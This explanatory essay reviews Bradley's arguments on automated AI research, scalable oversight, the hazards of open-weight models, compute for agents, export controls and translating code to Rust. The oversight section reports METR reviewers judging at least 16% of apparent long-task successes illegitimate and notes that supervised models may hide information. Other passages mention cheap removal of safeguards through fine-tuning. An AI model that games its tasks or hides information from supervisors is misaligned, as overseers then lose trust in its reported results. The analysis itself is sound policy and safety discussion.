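Bradley expected automated research to speed up progress, but he had doubts about a runaway effect in which each generation of AI builds a better one ever faster. Research teams at the leading companies already have more good ideas than they have compute to test, so an AI that produced more ideas of the same quality would only add to the backlog. To speed up progress, it would need better ideas than the average researcher at these companies, which he thought "quite unlikely, at least in the short term". AI could take over much of the engineering, but this might give only a one-time boost. He called the speed of the feedback loop the biggest unanswered question.

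The best evidence on this so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and observed no bottleneck. This counts against Bradley's view that scarce compute would soon limit the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the result rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but that compute could still become a limit later. A large one-time boost from engineering might also double the pace, and distinguishing that from sustained acceleration will require seeing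 whether the pace keeps rising.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bradley had predicted that companies would guard information about the speed of automated research. He worried that a six-month lead could come to mean a far larger gap in ability, leaving governments less time to react. He proposed that companies report some statistics to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but did not say which ones or whether the law should require this.

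OpenAI has since published figures voluntarily, and in *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI* it says it hopes to establish "a norm of public disclosure". But a company will leave out of public figures whatever might help its rivals, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions. A confidential report to a government office would largely avoid that problem, so Bradley's proposal would still be useful.

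### More compute for the supervisor

If AI does the research, someone has to judge whether its work is sound and its successors are safe. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Bradley is fairly optimistic about it, and suggests that developers might solve it "by simply providing more compute" to the supervising model, since reasoning models do better when they use more compute on a question.

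This could work where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. But it conflicts somewhat with his own warning about language models as the only judge. A supervisor that thinks for longer still lacks any information the other model has hidden, and may share that model's mistakes. More compute can strengthen the supervisor, but a developer who wants better results will give the other model more compute too.

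In its own tests, METR uses models to flag suspicious runs but has several people review what they flag. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, and a supervisor would often have to make similar judgments with no program to confirm them. The supervisor would also take compute away from experiments, and Bradley himself says research teams never have enough for those.

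## What does he argue about open-weight models, compute and government preparation?

Bradley co-wrote a paper in favour of doing AI research in public and, about a year later, another on the dangers of models that anyone can download. Between the two, he moved from EleutherAI to the UK government. The first paper hardly deals with releasing models, so the second does not retract it.

### Open research and open weights

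*EleutherAI* (2022), the "Science in the Open" paper by Phang, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the informal tone of the group's public chat server led researchers to share half-tested ideas and failed experiments, which seldom reach published papers. The team also saw a few people with little background in computer science become core contributors within weeks.

Working this way had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, and outsiders could publish the group's ideas first. The team also admitted that it could not check every conversation for dangerous information, and it relied on the community's norms instead.

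A year later, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, looked at what people can do with a model after its release. Bradley was third of the four authors. They argue that cheaper fine-tuning will probably make downloadable models more hazardous. They define hazard as how common and severe the sources of harm are. Risk also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, which they left for later work.

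Fine-tuning was already getting much cheaper in 2023. A method called LoRA cut the number of parameters trained in GPT-3 about ten-thousandfold, and combining it with lower-precision arithmetic cut the memory needed by a factor of 15. Other researchers had split training among computers with slow connections. With one such method, training took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a modern data centre, on a network a hundred times slower.

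Chan and colleagues' first argument is about small groups that want to carry out attacks:

1. Some groups already want to attack, and cheaper fine-tuning does not change what they would gain from it.
2. It lowers their costs, because a fine-tuned model can coach people who lack expertise.
3. It could also raise their costs by helping states to catch and punish them. But states can already afford the models they need. Their main difficulties are finding out who was responsible and reaching suspects abroad, and cheaper fine-tuning helps little with either.
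4. On balance the attackers' costs fall, so more of them will attack.

Step 2 is only partly established. Removing a model's safeguards was already very cheap in 2023 and needed no rare data. Adding a dangerous ability it lacks requires suitable training data, and Chan and colleagues were unsure whether attackers could get it. They also accepted that the models of the time did not seem to help with the attacks they had in mind, so the argument applied mainly to later models.

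Step 3 is weaker, because it treats defence mostly as deterrence. People also defend themselves by repairing software or developing medicines, and cheap fine-tuning may help them a lot. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the example of a team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and won a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Chan and colleagues allow for this, accepting that total damage could fall even if attacks became more common.

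Their second argument is that oversight will become harder if people can pool their computers or merge separately trained models, because more groups will build models that need testing for dangerous abilities. Testing is slow, expensive and imperfect. A government would struggle to impose it on a loose group of developers who may be anonymous, and one testing body might not keep up with all the models. The argument depends on pooled training working at a large scale. So far the strongest open-weight models have come from companies such as DeepSeek, which a government can identify, although it cannot easily track the versions that users make.

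Chan and colleagues wanted research into when the hazards might appear and how to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but they did not propose a ban. They also argued that independent researchers need to fine-tune models to study them, and that speakers of minority languages can adapt models to their needs when no large company would do it for them. Wide access may also keep a few companies and states from gaining too much power.

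### How much does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much open models add to deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. They call this the marginal risk. A model that gives out dangerous information adds little risk if the same information is easy to find online. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly did not measure marginal risk.

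Both papers could be right, since Chan and colleagues argue that the hazard increases but don't estimate by how much, and Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate it. The estimate also depends on which models a new release is compared with. In 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI company, released its open-weight Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. If every developer compares its model with those already released, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Thinking Machines calls this kind of comparison important but not sufficient.

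Thinking Machines also fine-tuned its own models to comply with harmful requests and tested them for new dangerous abilities. It found none, but it accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data may last longer. The company cites early studies in which this lowered scores on tests of dangerous abilities and left unrelated abilities intact, and it credits EleutherAI and AISI, among others, with work on the method. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, a step Chan and colleagues were unsure about. But a model that reasons well enough may work out the missing material itself.

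By the summer of 2026, companies were lobbying on both sides. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter defending open weights signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Anthropic supported open models where the risks are limited and wanted mandatory safety testing for sufficiently powerful ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models, so both have a financial interest in the outcome.

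### Cheap after a lag

In *Glimpses of AI Progress*, Bradley treats the spread of capable AI as more or less inevitable. Developers distil their large models into smaller ones that cost much less to run. Most valuable tasks have a fixed difficulty, so cheap models eventually become good enough for work such as a junior banker's, even if the best models still perform poorly on harder tasks. He expects the cost of intelligence to tend towards zero in the long run.

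When a reader of AI Pathways commented that wide proliferation was at least five to ten years away, Bradley replied that the price of GPT-4-level ability had fallen so quickly that later abilities should spread fast too. Another reader doubted that distillation would work equally well for all tasks. Bradley conceded that it works "particularly poorly" for recalling facts from the training data. He added that users can often supply the facts with the question, but that this weakness could still seriously affect some important tasks.

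The concession also matters for misuse, because a small model that reasons well but remembers little may lack the specialist knowledge that some attacks require. This is less of an obstacle for someone who already has the relevant documents and can give them to the model.

Bradley did not give a figure for the lag, but the gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of it. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was judging its own model, so the true gap may be longer.

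Even six months is a short time to prepare. In 2023 Chan and colleagues considered the objection that people would soon be able to train dangerous models from scratch anyway. They replied that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the price halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000, which would leave time to build defences. The arithmetic is correct, but the delay only helps if nobody publishes the weights of a comparable model in the meantime.

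### How many agents could the chips run?

A model that is free to download may still be expensive to run. Bradley considered an agent that could do many common office tasks of up to an hour, built on a model the size of DeepSeek's r1. He assumed that each agent would need a $300,000 server with eight Nvidia GH200 chips. He estimated that Stargate, OpenAI's planned $500 billion data-centre project, could run at least 3.1 million agents around the clock by 2029, and that the H100 chips already in the US could run about 125,000. If distillation made the agent small enough for one chip, Stargate could run about 25 million and the existing H100s about 1 million.

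Bradley's Stargate estimate does not match his server price. Spreading $500 billion over 25 million chips gives $20,000 per chip, but a $300,000 server with eight chips works out at $37,500 per chip. At that price, $500 billion would buy about 1.7 million servers. Bradley may have expected prices to fall by 2029, but he does not say so. Both calculations also assume that the whole budget goes to servers, leaving nothing for buildings or power.

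Bradley made a much larger error in the other direction by leaving out batching, which means serving many users with each pass through the model's weights. Operators do this because a chip has to read the weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and that takes far longer than the calculation for a single user. Bradley called his figure "a very loose lower bound". A reader who worked through the problem with a chatbot estimated 127 to 159 agents per server, assuming that a server produces 14,800 tokens a second and each agent needs 93.

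| | Bradley's total | At $300,000 a server |
|---|---|---|
| Implied price of a chip | $20,000 | $37,500 |
| Servers for $500 billion | 3.1 million | 1.7 million |
| One agent per server | 3.1 million | 1.7 million |
| 127 to 159 agents per server | 390 to 490 million | 210 to 270 million |

The bottom row is rough because a chatbot supplied the speeds. Agents on long tasks also need a lot of memory for their own working text, so fewer fit on a server. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 21 million agents, several times Bradley's original 3.1 million. He considered that number "not huge", so he concluded that compute would limit the number of agents for a couple of years. Compute may still be a limit if each task needs many agents or a much larger model, but his estimate does not establish this.

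### Who should get the compute?

Bradley expected a shortage of compute to force governments to make choices. He asks, but does not answer, whether companies, academic researchers or other groups should have priority, and whether governments could use their own compute to speed up research in the public interest.

He is more definite about China. The essay ends by announcing a second one, which would argue that AI is "a form of raw economic advantage" and that compute is the main means the US has to secure it. The first essay states this thesis without arguing for it. The thesis fits reasonably well with his belief that models will spread, because if both countries can download similar models, the one with more chips can still run more copies.

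There is good evidence that China is short of chips. In Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief, Liang, calls the limited capacity of Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, "basically unsolvable" for now and expects it to last at least three years. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 chips for the year, for all of China's AI companies. OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute just to run its automated research "intern".

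Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) counters that the controls may speed up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's estimate that V4 is only months behind the frontier gives this some support. If the estimate is right, chip controls have not kept the company's models far behind in capability. They probably do more to limit how many agents China can run and how many experiments its researchers can try.

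Compute providers could also help governments keep track of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which Bradley wrote with Alan Chan and others, considers three measures. Identifiers would show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring would flag problems as they happen, and logs would let investigators reconstruct events later. A company that hosts its own agents can use all three. When people run agents themselves, a cloud provider could require these measures of customers who rent large amounts of compute. This would miss agents small enough to run on a user's own machine, and distillation should make those more common. Even if stricter rules for cloud customers worked, the logs and monitoring would threaten privacy.

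### The Great Refactor

If dangerous abilities spread within months, governments can use those months to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Bradley and Sastry propose doing this for open-source software, the freely shared code that many companies and public services depend on. They want AI to translate 100 million lines of C and C++ into the programming language Rust before 2030.

About 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from memory errors, in which a program reads or overwrites memory it shouldn't. An attacker can exploit these errors to crash a system or run malicious code. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them before the program can run. Translating C and C++ code into Rust would therefore remove a whole class of flaws, whereas ordinary patching fixes them one at a time.

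A temporary nonprofit would do the work over three to five years. Its staff would pick widely used libraries with few maintainers and good tests, translate them, check that the new versions behave like the old ones, and help users switch. Bradley's rule is that models do best at what people can measure, and this job fits it because the old library gives a correct answer for almost any input. But tests can miss rare inputs. Old code often contains undocumented fixes for odd cases, and a rewrite can lose them, especially if it also improves the design, as Bradley and Sastry want.

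They say that human review now takes more time than translation, which makes their target look ambitious. If 40 of the staff did nothing but review code for five years, at 220 working days a year, each would have to approve about 2,300 lines a day. In practice, people would look closely at only a small part of the code and rely on automated checks for the rest.

The project would cost $100 million, or $1 a line. Bradley and Sastry first ask the US government for the whole amount, but their detailed plan asks for $50–75 million and expects companies to contribute 30–40% of the total. They estimate savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. The expected cost of a vulnerability is then $27,000, made up of $24,000 for possible exploitation and $3,000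 for the fix. Since 70% are memory errors, translation saves an average of $18,900 per vulnerability. Savings of $2 billion would therefore require the code to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one in every thousand lines.

That average cost may be too high for old libraries whose worst bugs people have already found. But a single flaw in a popular library can cause billions of dollars of damage, as Heartbleed did in 2014, so the average could also be too low. The project would need only a twentieth of the estimated savings to pay for itself.

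Bradley and Sastry also point out that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, so it is better evidence for using Rust than for translating old code. They cite the 2021 Log4j flaw, which was in a Java library, to show how few people maintain some critical software, and they acknowledge that it was not a memory error.

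AI has also made it easier to find and patch flaws in existing code, which is the alternative to translating it. Thinking Machines recounts Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. If AI can find and patch flaws this quickly, there is less reason to rewrite a library that still works well. Translation still makes the most sense for code with many memory errors and too few maintainers to handle a large number of reports. With either approach, the benefit depends on organisations installing the new versions, and Bradley and Sastry note that critical infrastructure often runs on outdated software.
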